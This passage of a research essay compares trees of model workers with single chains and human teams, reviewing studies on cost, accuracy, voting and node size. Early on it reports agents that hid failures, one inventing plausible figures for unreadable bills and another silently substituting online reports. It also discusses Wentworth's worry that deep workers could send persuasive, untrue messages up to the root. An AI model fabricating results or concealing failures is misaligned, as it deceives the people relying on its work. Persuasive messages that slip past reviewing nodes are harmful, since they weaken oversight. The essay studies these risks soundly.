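How far benchmark horizons overstate ability at real work is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. At a ratio of 33, a projected horizon of ten hours would correspond to 18 minutes of real work, not far above Ought's ten-minute turns. Part of this gap may come from missing information, though, because real work inside a company relies on context that a good node would have to supply.

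*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, late 2025) directly compares people and AI agents on the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers hired 48 professionals, three for each task, and tested four agents. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task. The researchers could estimate costs for only two of the agents, which came to $0.94 and $2.39 per task.

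The agents' success rates were also 32.5–49.5% lower than the human workers'. Some agents hid their failures. One couldn't extract the figures from photographed bills, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered a finished spreadsheet. Another struggled to read the company reports it was given and switched without warning to reports it found online. Wang and colleagues suspect that training may encourage this if it rewards delivering an output without checking the steps. A parent node would struggle to spot an invented figure.

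These agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now several generations old, so the success rates are out of date. The comparison of how people and agents worked may stay accurate for longer. They shared 83% of their steps and almost always took those steps in the same order. They differed mostly in how well they carried out each step.

### Does failure with people predict failure with models?

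John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that human organisations already give good reason to doubt decomposition as a general strategy. His reasoning carries over to models because the proposed trees would consist of workers that imitate people. Put as a series of premises, the inference from human trees to model trees goes like this:

1. People who each did a small part of a hard problem did much worse than one person with enough time.
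2. Splitting the problem was what made them worse.
3. Models have the same limitations that made splitting costly for people.
4. Important problems contain parts that cannot avoid this cost.

If all four hold, trees of models will do badly on important problems too.

The relays support the claim that people did worse. Wentworth agreed that some work splits well, and gave assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. He objected that solving alignment by decomposition would require splitting nearly every subproblem successfully, and that a single part people can't split could ruin the result.

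It is much less clear that splitting the work was to blame. Players in the relays also had only ten-minute turns and relied on notes from strangers who had little practice at writing them. On a five-hour problem, if players spend eight minutes of each turn reading, the short turns alone make the team five times slower, even if it splits the work perfectly. To isolate the effect of splitting, Ought would have needed teams with longer turns, or one person who worked in ten-minute sessions and forgot everything in between.

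Models do not share all human limitations either. They read faster, and reinforcement learning has moved them somewhat away from imitating human writing. One of Wentworth's critics also argued that economists attribute most inefficiency in organisations to conflicting interests, which copies of a single worker do not have. On this view, an almost unlimited supply of free and loyal labour should overcome many problems that real companies face.

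Wentworth replied that people can share a goal and still not know what to do. He had worked at start-ups with about 20 employees who broadly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Prices help with this because they show people what something costs others. Another commenter described housemates who trusted one another completely but spent hours each week negotiating rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. Charging each person for the infection risk they brought home ended most of the arguments.

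This part of the criticism does apply to models. Even a loyal worker lacks information if it can't tell whether its parent wants the wall area before or after subtracting the windows. The critic who stressed conflicting interests accepted that gathering such information takes work, but thought a tree with abundant labour could do it. That is plausible when a worker knows which facts it needs, but less so when neither the worker nor its parent notices that anything is missing, as happened with the film reviews.

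Wentworth's other main concern was that large trees select for persuasive messages. A worker deep in a tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something. If the argument is persuasive, each node above it may pass it on. If one in 10,000 workers sent such a message, a tree of a million workers would produce 100. Even if no worker had bad intentions, the messages that reached the root would be the ones workers found hardest to resist, whether or not they were true.

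Better reasoning could help parents reject these messages, but it could also make the messages more persuasive. A commenter asked whether a tree would resist selection if many of its workers could run experiments. Experiments would protect questions with testable answers, such as whether a program works, but would do little for philosophical arguments, which models still handle worse than people do.

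The last premise depends on the size of a node. A relay of workers with ten minutes each can't fix a bug that takes 40 minutes of continuous thought, but a single worker with an 80% horizon of an hour and a half usually can. As horizons grow, fewer parts of a problem are too large for a node.

Wentworth could fairly answer that this abandons the original idea. He had observed that a group of 100 can always match one of its members by letting that member do the whole job. Supporters of decomposition needed to show that a group could succeed while everyone did only a small part. A tree whose nodes each do a day's work may solve the problem without showing that.

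The human results are therefore weak evidence that model trees will fail because their workers can't get enough done. They are better evidence that model trees will lose useful context between nodes, since faster reading and longer reasoning don't by themselves restore it.

### Does success with models predict success with people?

It is no safer to assume that a method that works with model workers would be practical with human ones. Meyerson and colleagues solved their puzzle of more than a million moves with separate model calls for every move. If three people each spent 30 seconds on every move instead, they would need 25,000 hours of labour, or over 12 years of full-time work for one person. Hiring more people wouldn't shorten the work much, because each move depends on the one before. Even working around the clock with no disagreements, the team would need 347 days.

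A successful model tree shows that a workable split exists. If every node answers its question correctly from the information it is given, people who could answer the same questions could also assemble the right result. But people may be unable to answer them, because each node might contain hours of work or a model might have drawn on specialist knowledge that few people have. The model at the root might also have been able to answer without the tree, which then only looked useful.

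An experimenter could check this by giving people the model's subquestions and nothing else. The overlap that Wang and colleagues found between human and agent steps gives some reason for optimism. They also tried giving human steps to an agent. When the agent received the steps a person had used to process the photographed bills, it read the bills one at a time and completed the task correctly. On a different task, the agent got stuck looking for files and the human steps didn't help, probably because it already had the right steps but couldn't carry them out.

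### What a fair comparison has to match

A comparison between human and model trees can be misleading if the same time limit gives one side more time to work. With ten minutes on the clock, a person might have only two minutes left after reading, while a model spends nearly all of its turn on the problem. An experimenter can match either the total time or the time left after reading, and should report which. Matching total time is right for someone who needs an answer by a deadline. Matching the time left after reading is better for learning whether people and models cope differently with the task being split up.

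The comparison also depends on the human workers' expertise. METR's experienced professionals are a demanding comparison for a model that writes software, whereas Ought deliberately used judges who had not read the review. If a model tree beats people who know nothing about a subject, it may be only because the model knows the subject.

Human workers' independence is harder for models to match. Models often share errors, but people are not fully independent either. Ought's judges tended to believe the claims they saw, and their average estimates were mostly above 50% even for false claims that the experts had invented. Counting five people or five model calls as five independent votes overstates the evidence in both cases, though perhaps by different amounts.

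Finally, human and model workers may cost very different amounts. At the average prices Wang and colleagues found, one person's fee would pay for about ten attempts by the more expensive agent.

The choice can reverse which kind of worker does better. Suppose a tree has 40 nodes, all of which must be right. A person spends ten minutes on each node, costs $5 per node and is right 98% of the time. A model call costs 25 cents and is right 95% of the time. If each node gets one answer, the whole tree is right 45% of the time with human workers and 13% of the time with models.

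Now match the money instead. Five dollars pays for 20 model calls, more than enough to keep sampling until one answer leads by three votes, which takes about 3.3 calls on average. If the calls err independently, each node is then almost always right. But suppose that 3 of the model's 5 percentage points of error are shared, so that every call gives the same wrong answer on 3% of nodes:

| What the comparison matches | Success of human tree | Success of model tree |
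|---|---|---|
| Answers per node | 45% | 13% |
| Money per node, model errors independent | 45% | 99% |
| Money per node, 3 of 5 points of model error shared | 45% | 30% |

The model tree is first less reliable than the human tree, then much more reliable, then less reliable again, although neither worker's accuracy has changed. Because voting is so cheap, the average accuracy of a model call hardly matters. The two trees are equally reliable when the model's shared errors fall to 2% of nodes, the same as a person's error rate. Below that rate, the model tree is both cheaper and more reliable. Above it, extra calls cannot make the model tree as reliable as the human one, and the money is better spent on a person for the nodes where the model's copies agree on a wrong answer, if someone can identify those nodes.

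## One long chain of reasoning or a tree, at equal cost

The tokens that a tree of model workers uses could instead pay for one long model call. If that call can read the whole question, plan its own steps and correct its own slips, dividing the work seems to add only the trouble of passing messages. An overseer might still prefer a tree because small steps are easier to check, but as an argument about accuracy the case against splitting has three premises:

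- A single chain has at least as much information as the workers in a tree.
- It makes good use of that information.
- It gets as much out of a given amount of computation as the tree does.

A single chain also does some splitting. Nadgir and colleagues describe a chain of thought as treelike by construction, because each step picks one branch out of several. The choice is therefore between a split the model works out as it goes and one that somebody imposes from outside.

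### Messages cannot add information

The premise about information has a theorem behind it. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context that a single chain can read, and M the messages that workers write after reading C. Then

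I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Here I is *mutual information*, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the context they came from does.

Suppose a house survey gives the area of a window, which is equally likely to be 3 or 5 square metres. A worker who reads the survey learns the area, which is one bit of information. If the worker tells the parent only that the room has one window, the parent learns nothing about the area and has to guess.

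The same holds for error rates. A worker with the full context C could write out the messages M and apply any rule that a worker with only M could use, with the same error rate. The lowest achievable error rate from C is therefore no higher than the lowest from M.

### What the inequality leaves out

This proof compares ideal readers and doesn't include a token budget. Real models don't use all of their context, and Tran and Kiela write C̃ for the degraded context that a model effectively uses. The inequality guarantees that C is at least as informative as M, but it doesn't guarantee this for C̃. If a single chain uses a long document poorly and a tree's workers each use a short passage well, the tree may retain more of the relevant information.

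*Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave reasoning models the same problems alone, after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, and as part of a longer conversation. The irrelevant context shortened their reasoning. A model may therefore leave much of its thinking budget unused when the material is hardest to search.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* derives a condition under which splitting makes up for this. In its model, a worker loses accuracy as its context grows, which a fresh worker would avoid, but each handoff to a fresh worker carries a fixed penalty. Splitting does better on every sufficiently long task if the avoidable losses add up to more than the penalty for one handoff, and never does better otherwise.

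To see why length matters, suppose each step already in the context adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an error at the next step, and a handoff adds 5 points. On a task of 10 steps, the growing context adds about 4.5 points of error for a single chain. For two workers who do 5 steps each, it adds 2 points, and the handoff raises their total to 7. On a task of 20 steps, the total is 19 points for the single chain and 14 for the two workers. A task like the million-move puzzle is far longer than any length at which the two approaches would break even.

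The argument also leaves out computation. The number 8,633 contains all the information needed to find its two prime factors. A message that gives them as 89 and 97 adds no information in the technical sense, but it saves the reader the work of finding them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proved a similar result for agents who all start with the same evidence, and warned that it does not show whether communicating agents or independent samples do better with the same number of tokens. A model with limited ability can improve by computing more on the same evidence, and exchanging messages is one way to do that.

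Even the premise about information fails when the workers have information that the single chain lacks. This happens if each worker searches a different archive, or if the documents are too long for one context window. Suppose three workers each observe a different one of three light switches, every switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether an odd number are on. One or two workers' observations give no information about the answer, but three short messages are enough to determine it. A vote on the answer would be useless because the workers have to share what they observed.

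### Equal thinking budgets on multi-hop questions

Experiments are needed to show how much these gaps matter. Tran and Kiela used *multi-hop* questions, which need several facts in sequence. For example, to name the country where a museum's architect was born, you first have to identify the architect and then find the birthplace. They took the questions from FRAMES and the four-hop part of MuSiQue, and tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

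A single chain received the whole thinking budget. In the sequential split, a planner broke the question into ordered steps, workers took equal shares of the budget, and a final call combined their results. Other systems divided the question into parallel subtasks, held a debate, gave workers different roles, or had a judge pick the best of several independent answers. These are the average shares of questions answered correctly, across both question sets and all four models:

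| Thinking budget (tokens) | Single chain | Sequential split | Parallel subtasks | Debate | Best of several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.342 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

With budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single chain had the highest average. At large budgets, systems in which several workers attempted the whole question nearly caught up, but those that divided the question did not. The budget was only an upper limit, and the systems that nearly caught up used more of it than the single chain did. With 10,000 tokens allowed, Qwen3 used about 1,500 per MuSiQue question as a single chain, 4,500 in a debate and 6,200 when it produced several answers for a judge.

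The order was reversed at 100 tokens. Tran and Kiela discount this result because no system produced a useful reasoning trace at that budget. But this setting is the closest to the first model workers, since GPT-3 also had to answer after little or no reasoning. Splitting the task at least gives such a worker intermediate results to build on.

The reversal is smaller than the averages suggest. Most of the gap comes from the Gemini models, which can exceed their thinking budget because Google's software treats it as a guide. With a budget of 100 tokens per FRAMES question, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported use was 84 tokens as a single chain, with 37% accuracy, and 281 tokens as a sequential split, with 65% accuracy. With the two open models, where the researchers could enforce the limit, splitting raised average accuracy only from 26% to 28%. At 1,000 tokens, the same two models averaged 34% as a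 single chain and 29% when split. On these questions, splitting seems to make up slightly for shallow reasoning, but to hurt once a worker can reason for a few hundred tokens.

A stronger model may lose less from splitting a question. With no cap on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro answered 49.1% of the MuSiQue questions as a single chain and 48.9% as a sequential split. Memorisation doesn't appear to explain the single chain's lead. After a model thoroughly reworded the MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash still did better as a single chain, by 36% to 31% at 1,000 tokens.

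### Damaged reasoning and different mistakes

Tran and Kiela also tested their prediction that splitting becomes more competitive when a single chain uses its context badly. They let Qwen3 think for up to 1,000 tokens, damaged the resulting text, and had the model answer. With undamaged text, the single chain scored 26.0% on MuSiQue and the sequential split scored 22.9%.

| Damage to the reasoning | Single chain | Sequential split |
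|---|---|---|
| Random words replace 30% of it | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| Random words replace 50% of it | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| Random words replace 70% of it | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Blanks replace 70% of it | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| The researchers delete 70% of it | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| The researchers add 30 irrelevant sentences | 25.6% | 23.3% |

Splitting the work did better only when random words or blanks replaced most of the reasoning. This is probably because the replacements damaged each worker's reasoning but not the result it passed on, so later workers started with undamaged input.

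This test supports trees less than it first appears to, because it damaged the model's own notes, whereas the theory was about models that struggle with a long or noisy input. The test has more to do with self-conditioning, where earlier mistakes lead to later ones. It suggests that passing on short results can protect later workers from a badly corrupted trace, but real traces are seldom 70% random words.

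The two systems also failed in different ways. Tran and Kiela sorted 1,175 MuSiQue questions by which system answered them correctly with 1,000 tokens:

| Who was right | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 265 | 209 |
| Single chain only | 124 | 96 |
| Sequential split only | 72 | 60 |
| Neither | 714 | 810 |

When only the single chain was right, its reasoning had usually stayed close to the wording of the question, while the split's had moved further from it. Gemini's split considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as its single chain. In 23 of the 124 cases, the right answer appeared somewhere in the split's reasoning but not in its final reply. When only the split was right, the wider search had helped. Gemini's split had mentioned the right answer in its reasoning in 42% of those cases, compared with 13% for the single chain.

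The single chain and the split mostly failed on the same questions. When Gemini split the questions, it missed 71% of them overall, but 91% of those it missed with a single chain. Choosing the better system for every question would raise accuracy only from the single chain's 33% to 39%. On questions that both missed, they tended to pursue different wrong candidates, so a parent node might be able to run both and treat disagreement as a sign that neither answer is reliable.

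### Teams of agents that use tools

Multi-hop questions have a fixed order and need no tools, so they may be unusually poorly suited to splitting. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks in which agents act, observe the result and adjust. They tested 260 configurations, varying the model, benchmark and team structure. A journal version appeared as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

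The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. *Independent* agents worked in parallel, and a final call joined their outputs without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator assigned work and checked the results. *Decentralised* agents debated one another, and *hybrid* teams combined an orchestrator with discussion between agents. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% means a rise from 35% to 63%.

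| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The extremes differ in whether the task had parts worth giving to separate agents. In one Minecraft task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. In financial analysis, one agent could study company filings while others read the news and assessed operations, and the orchestrator needed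 all three reports.

Splitting the work also left less reasoning for each turn. Kim and colleagues matched the total reasoning budget at an average of 4,800 tokens per trial. A single agent took about 7 turns and a centralised team about 28, so the agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the team about 170. The budgets may have been matched less closely than that, because Kim and colleagues elsewhere equate extra turns with extra tokens. But under any fixed budget, the more calls a tree makes, the fewer tokens each call can use on average.

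### The 45% threshold and the error figures

Kim and colleagues concluded that additional agents bring negative returns once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents depends on P, the single agent's score. In standardised units, the effect is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P.

It reaches zero at P = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which the paper converts to a score of roughly 45%. A strong agent leaves fewer failures for teammates to fix, but the overhead of coordination remains.

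The exact threshold deserves little weight. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be far from 45%. The 0.236 is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for the correlation between results from the same benchmark. Some results also don't fit the threshold. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already completed 63%, and centralised teams did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where it completed only 34%.

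The full regression fits modestly, explaining about 37% of the variation in configurations held out of the fit (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. The full regression picked the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations, but these came from the same benchmarks as the rest of the data. For a new kind of task, it would be safer to ask whether its parts depend on one another than to apply the 45% rule.

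Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' traces. The rate of final failures could not have risen 17-fold, because single agents already failed more than half the time. On their other measure, which compares the failure rates of teams and single agents, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

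Central checking probably still helps. Failures to use information established earlier fell from 16–25% with single agents to 8% with centralised teams, and contradictions also fell. But the 17.2 figure doesn't apply to independent workers in general, because the independent teams in this study didn't vote and nobody compared their answers. Error amplification also didn't predict success once the regression included the other measures of coordination.

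### Comparing teams with votes

A team of agents that beats a single answer may have won only because it made more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies, including some from Tran and Kiela and from Kim and colleagues. The audit separated comparisons with a single quick answer from those in which the single model could also vote over several samples or had the same budget as the team.

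In a study by Choi, Zhu and Li, across 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a majority vote over five agents' first answers, before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time. After the agents debated, their answer was right 71.5% of the time. The improvement over a single answer came from the extra samples, and the debate reduced it.

The audit found similar results elsewhere:

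- Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single quick answer, 53 lost their advantage when the single model could vote over several samples.
- Against voting or matched budgets, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and failed to come out ahead in 74% of 474 comparisons.
- In the two studies that matched a budget, the average deficit was only 1.2 points. Without the sequential split, Tran and Kiela's remaining systems came out 0.2 points ahead of the single chain.

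These averages do not estimate how often splitting fails in general, because six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits and one study contributed 180 of the 516 configurations. Many of the teams also debated or voted without dividing the task. Still, the audit gives a good reason to distrust reports that compare a tree with only one ordinary answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also worked out how many samples would make a fair comparison. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and after the first round each agent reads the others' latest messages. If the reply makes up a fraction r of the tokens in one ordinary sample, the debate costs as much as

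K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

samples. Five agents who debate for three rounds with r = 0.2 use as many tokens as 23 samples, although they make only 15 calls. Reading each other's messages accounts for the difference. The same accounting matters for a tree that copies the question and earlier results into every node. Tran and Kiela's budget counted thinking tokens but not prompts, so their multi-agent systems could reread such material without charge.

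### Better splitters or better answerers

In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied whether a tree that can use a reasoning model at only some of its nodes should use it to divide the question or to answer the parts. On competition maths problems, one model planned the subtasks and marked which depended on which, and another model carried them out.

Enlarging the answering model improved accuracy much more than enlarging the planner. With a 14-billion-parameter ordinary model as the planner, reasoning versions of the answering model, distilled from DeepSeek's R1, did better than ordinary versions at all three sizes, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

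The smaller reasoning models produced fewer invalid plans than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model produced more, perhaps because it followed the required format less closely. Liu and colleagues recommend a strong model for answering and a model with basic instruction-following ability for planning.

However, the evidence is weaker for planning than for answering. The experiment measured how many problems the system solved when testing answering, but for planning with reasoning models it counted only badly formatted plans. A well-formatted plan can still divide the problem badly. The answering model also saw the original problem at every step, so a capable one could make up for a poor plan by solving the whole problem itself. It could not do this in a tree with restricted context, where a good split would probably matter more.

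Kim and colleagues found something similar on web browsing. In centralised teams, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, for all three companies' models. This supports spending on the workers, at least when the orchestrator's job is fairly simple. The result may not extend to every tree, because models in Epoch AI's trials struggled more with open-ended planning than with clearly defined work.

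Liu and colleagues also measured the cost of splitting with GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model. Here the single chain is one call told to think step by step, and the split is the planned set of subtasks:

| Task | Single chain: score | Single chain: tokens | Split: score | Split: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 93.2 | 396 | 90.7 | 1,943 |
| Competition maths | 50.7 | 890 | 48.1 | 4,330 |
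| Programming | 86.3 | 725 | 84.0 | 3,857 |
| Multi-hop reading | 63.0 | 1,467 | 65.5 | 6,600 |
| A story containing five trivia answers | 49.8 | 591 | 64.6 | 3,432 |

The split helped most with the story task, where the model had to answer five separate trivia questions and work the answers into a narrative. On maths and programming, it used about five times as many tokens and did slightly worse. The comparisons did not give both methods the same number of tokens, and the extra tokens would have been enough for several more single chains. Liu and colleagues' own system chose a method for each question and used a single call about 85% of the time.

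Splitting a task can occasionally save tokens. In an example from *D-CORE* (2026), the reasoning model Qwen3-8B used 1,616 tokens thinking about a request that involved several tools. When the researchers prompted it to divide the request into three subtasks and then gave it those subtasks instead of the original request, it used 799 in total and got the right answer. This is a single case, and the researchers acknowledge that the approach does not always work.

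### How close these systems are to a decomposition tree

None of the main systems in these experiments was a full decomposition tree, in which workers at several levels each receive only the contents of their own node.

| System | What a worker sees | Is it a tree with isolated nodes? |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela: sequential split | The whole question, the full plan and earlier results | No |
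| Tran and Kiela: parallel subtasks | The whole question and its own subtask | Partly, because workers don't see one another's results |
| Tran and Kiela: debate, roles, several answers | The whole question | No, because nobody divides it |
| Kim and colleagues: centralised team | Messages from the orchestrator and a shared environment | Partly, with one level of workers and several rounds |
| Kim and colleagues: other teams | The shared environment and, in some teams, other agents' messages | No |
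| Liu and colleagues: planned subtasks | The whole question and earlier results | No |

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi goes further and classifies Tran and Kiela's sequential split as a single line of thought that keeps refining itself. On that reading, their central comparison is between one uninterrupted chain and the same chain with pauses, and the pauses lower the score by about four points at 1,000 tokens.

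Showing every worker the whole question helps protect the system from a bad split, because a worker can see what the subtask is for, but it also exposes workers to distractions that a restricted context would leave out. These experiments therefore can't show whether truly isolating the workers would have made the results better or worse. Most of the questions were also short, so a single chain had little to keep track of.

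An experiment in the PACE paper comes closer to isolation. Five agents, all copies of the non-reasoning model Llama 3.1 8B, debated which of four candidates was best. Every agent received the same four criteria favouring a wrong candidate, but only two of the six criteria favouring the right one. The agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, and used 23,604 tokens. A single call given all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens.

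The discussion failed because agents left out information that only they had. Only 6% of the problems had discussions in which every agent mentioned all its private criteria. The right answer could be worked out from the evidence but not from the messages, which is the kind of loss that the data-processing inequality allows for.

Better reasoning did not fix this in a smaller follow-up with 50 problems. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 solved every problem when it saw all the evidence and none when agents had to share it. About 94% of the text it produced was thinking that the other agents never saw. In a decomposition tree, a parent could ask each worker to return its conclusion and the facts behind it, though this would make messages longer.

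## When smaller nodes still reduce errors

Most of these comparisons tested whether to split a task at all. Splitting a task also means choosing the *node size*, which is how much of the task each node gets. If a task has s steps and each node handles m of them, the tree has s/m nodes. The node size can range from m = 1, where each step has its own node, to m = s, where a single chain does the whole task. With GPT-3 there was little choice of node size, because it often failed at a single step. A model that can add two thousand numbers in one turn could work at many sizes, so it is worth calculating which is best.

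### A square-root rule for node size

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* also derives the node size that best balances the cost of handoffs against that of crowded contexts. Suppose each handoff adds h to the chance of failure, and each step already in the context adds a to the chance of an error at the next step. With m steps per node, handoffs cost h/m per step. A worker has about m/2 earlier steps in its context on average, which costs about a × m/2 per step. The sum is smallest when

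m = √(2h/a).

The paper's example is a ledger in which each transaction depends on the ones before. With values chosen for illustration, each transaction in the context adds about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of an error, and each handoff costs about 2 points. The rule gives 4.5 transactions per node. For a ledger of 100 transactions, the paper's full formula gives:

| Transactions per node | Chance that the whole ledger is right |
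|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 100 (single chain) | 0.002% |

Nodes that handle one transaction do as badly as nodes that handle 20, because handoffs cause errors at the small nodes and crowded contexts cause errors at the large ones.

The paper also tested its approach on a real ledger task with one model and nodes of five transactions. It measured the two drawbacks separately and used them to predict that splitting would start to improve results at 10 transactions. Splitting improved results at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 points of the prediction each time. The shortest ledger had 20 transactions, so the test doesn't show where the advantage begins.

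Splitting starts to help at very different input lengths on different tasks. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 70B, a non-reasoning model, had to pick one letter from each word in a list and join the letters. Splitting the list began to beat voting among several answers to the whole list somewhere between 20 and 50 words. When the model had to replace each word with its length and then reverse the list, splitting began to win at about 5 to 7 words.

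If better reasoning makes errors grow more slowly with context, the best node size increases, but only by the square root of the improvement. For example, if errors grow a quarter as fast, the best size doubles. Clearer handoffs reduce the best size because each extra node then adds less error.

### A million moves, one per node

The best-known case for very small nodes is from November 2025, when Meyerson and colleagues solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes more than a million moves. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

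The prompt for each move contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The worker returned the next move and the position it would produce, and both went into the next prompt. A lead of three votes decided each move.

To choose a model, the researchers measured error rates on a random sample of moves. Small models without reasoning made errors about as often as more advanced reasoning models, and the rates stayed steady as the number of disks grew. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but its higher price outweighed the benefit of needing fewer votes. The open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b had the lowest projected cost. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning, because they found OpenAI's service more reliable over millions of calls. In two trial runs on 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times.

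The full run got every move right. Most moves needed only the first three votes, and a looser rule that accepted the first answer to reach three votes would have worked too.

The system also discarded answers as suspect if they were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The error rate rose sharply in answers over about 700 tokens, from roughly one in a thousand to one in ten. Few answers were this long, so removing them barely changed the average error rate. They mattered because their errors often fell on the same moves. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole puzzle. This happened much more often when the system kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones.

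The cut-off of 750 tokens suits a model that normally answers this question briefly. A reasoning model may write far more even when nothing is wrong, so a tree builder would have to find a new threshold for each model and type of node.

### Why voting gets expensive in larger nodes

Meyerson and colleagues also calculated what would happen if each node made several moves, assuming that two votes count as the same answer only if all m moves match. If each move is right with probability p, a sample gets the whole sequence right with probability p^m. The most likely wrong answer is a sequence with one particular mistake, which has probability p^(m−1) × (1 − p).

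Added together, these two make up a share p^(m−1) of all samples. The rest contain other mistakes and don't help either leading answer, so the system needs 1/p^(m−1) samples for each useful vote. A larger node also costs m times as much per sample, but the tree has m times fewer nodes, so those effects cancel. If c is the cost of one step and k is the required lead, the expected total is about

c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1)).

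The cost therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps per node. How quickly depends on the accuracy of each step:

| Steps per node | Cost at 90% accuracy per step | Cost at 99% | Cost at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 34,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10^45 | 23,000 | 2.7 |

Each column shows cost relative to one-step nodes with the same accuracy and the same required lead. At 90% accuracy, the cost quickly becomes prohibitive beyond a few steps per node. At 99.9%, a node of 100 steps costs only 10% more than 100 nodes of one step. GPT-5's error rate in the running-total test was about 1 in 9,800 per addition, and at that rate a node of 1,000 steps would cost only 11% more than 1,000 nodes of one step. The extra cost stays modest as long as m is well below 1/(1 − p).

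Two assumptions in the formula also favour small nodes. The first is that a worker never corrects its own earlier steps, which reasoning models often do. The second is that handoffs are harmless. This is reasonable for the Towers of Hanoi, where the next worker needs to know only the positions of the disks, but few practical tasks can be summarised so compactly and completely.

### Who found the steps?

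The main objection to the experiment is that people had already done the hard part. Every prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle, and the researchers had decided in advance that each step would be a single move. A short computer program could have followed the same strategy.

Meyerson and colleagues replied that they wanted to measure execution separately from insight. When an experiment mixes the two, it is hard to tell which one failed. They also noted that models usually suggest this strategy themselves when nobody supplies one. They wanted to test whether model calls could carry out a very long plan without an error, and a puzzle with known answers made this easy to check.

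They also began to automate the splitting. In a preliminary system, some workers proposed ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. The system gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but the researchers left open whether some important problems have no workable split, or none that anyone could find with reasonable effort. Their main experiment shows that a tree can execute a good split extremely reliably, but provides little evidence that it can find one.

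### When one step is too small

One-step nodes can fail even with the strategy and steps supplied. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same approach to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places along a line. The puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, far fewer than the million in the Towers of Hanoi.

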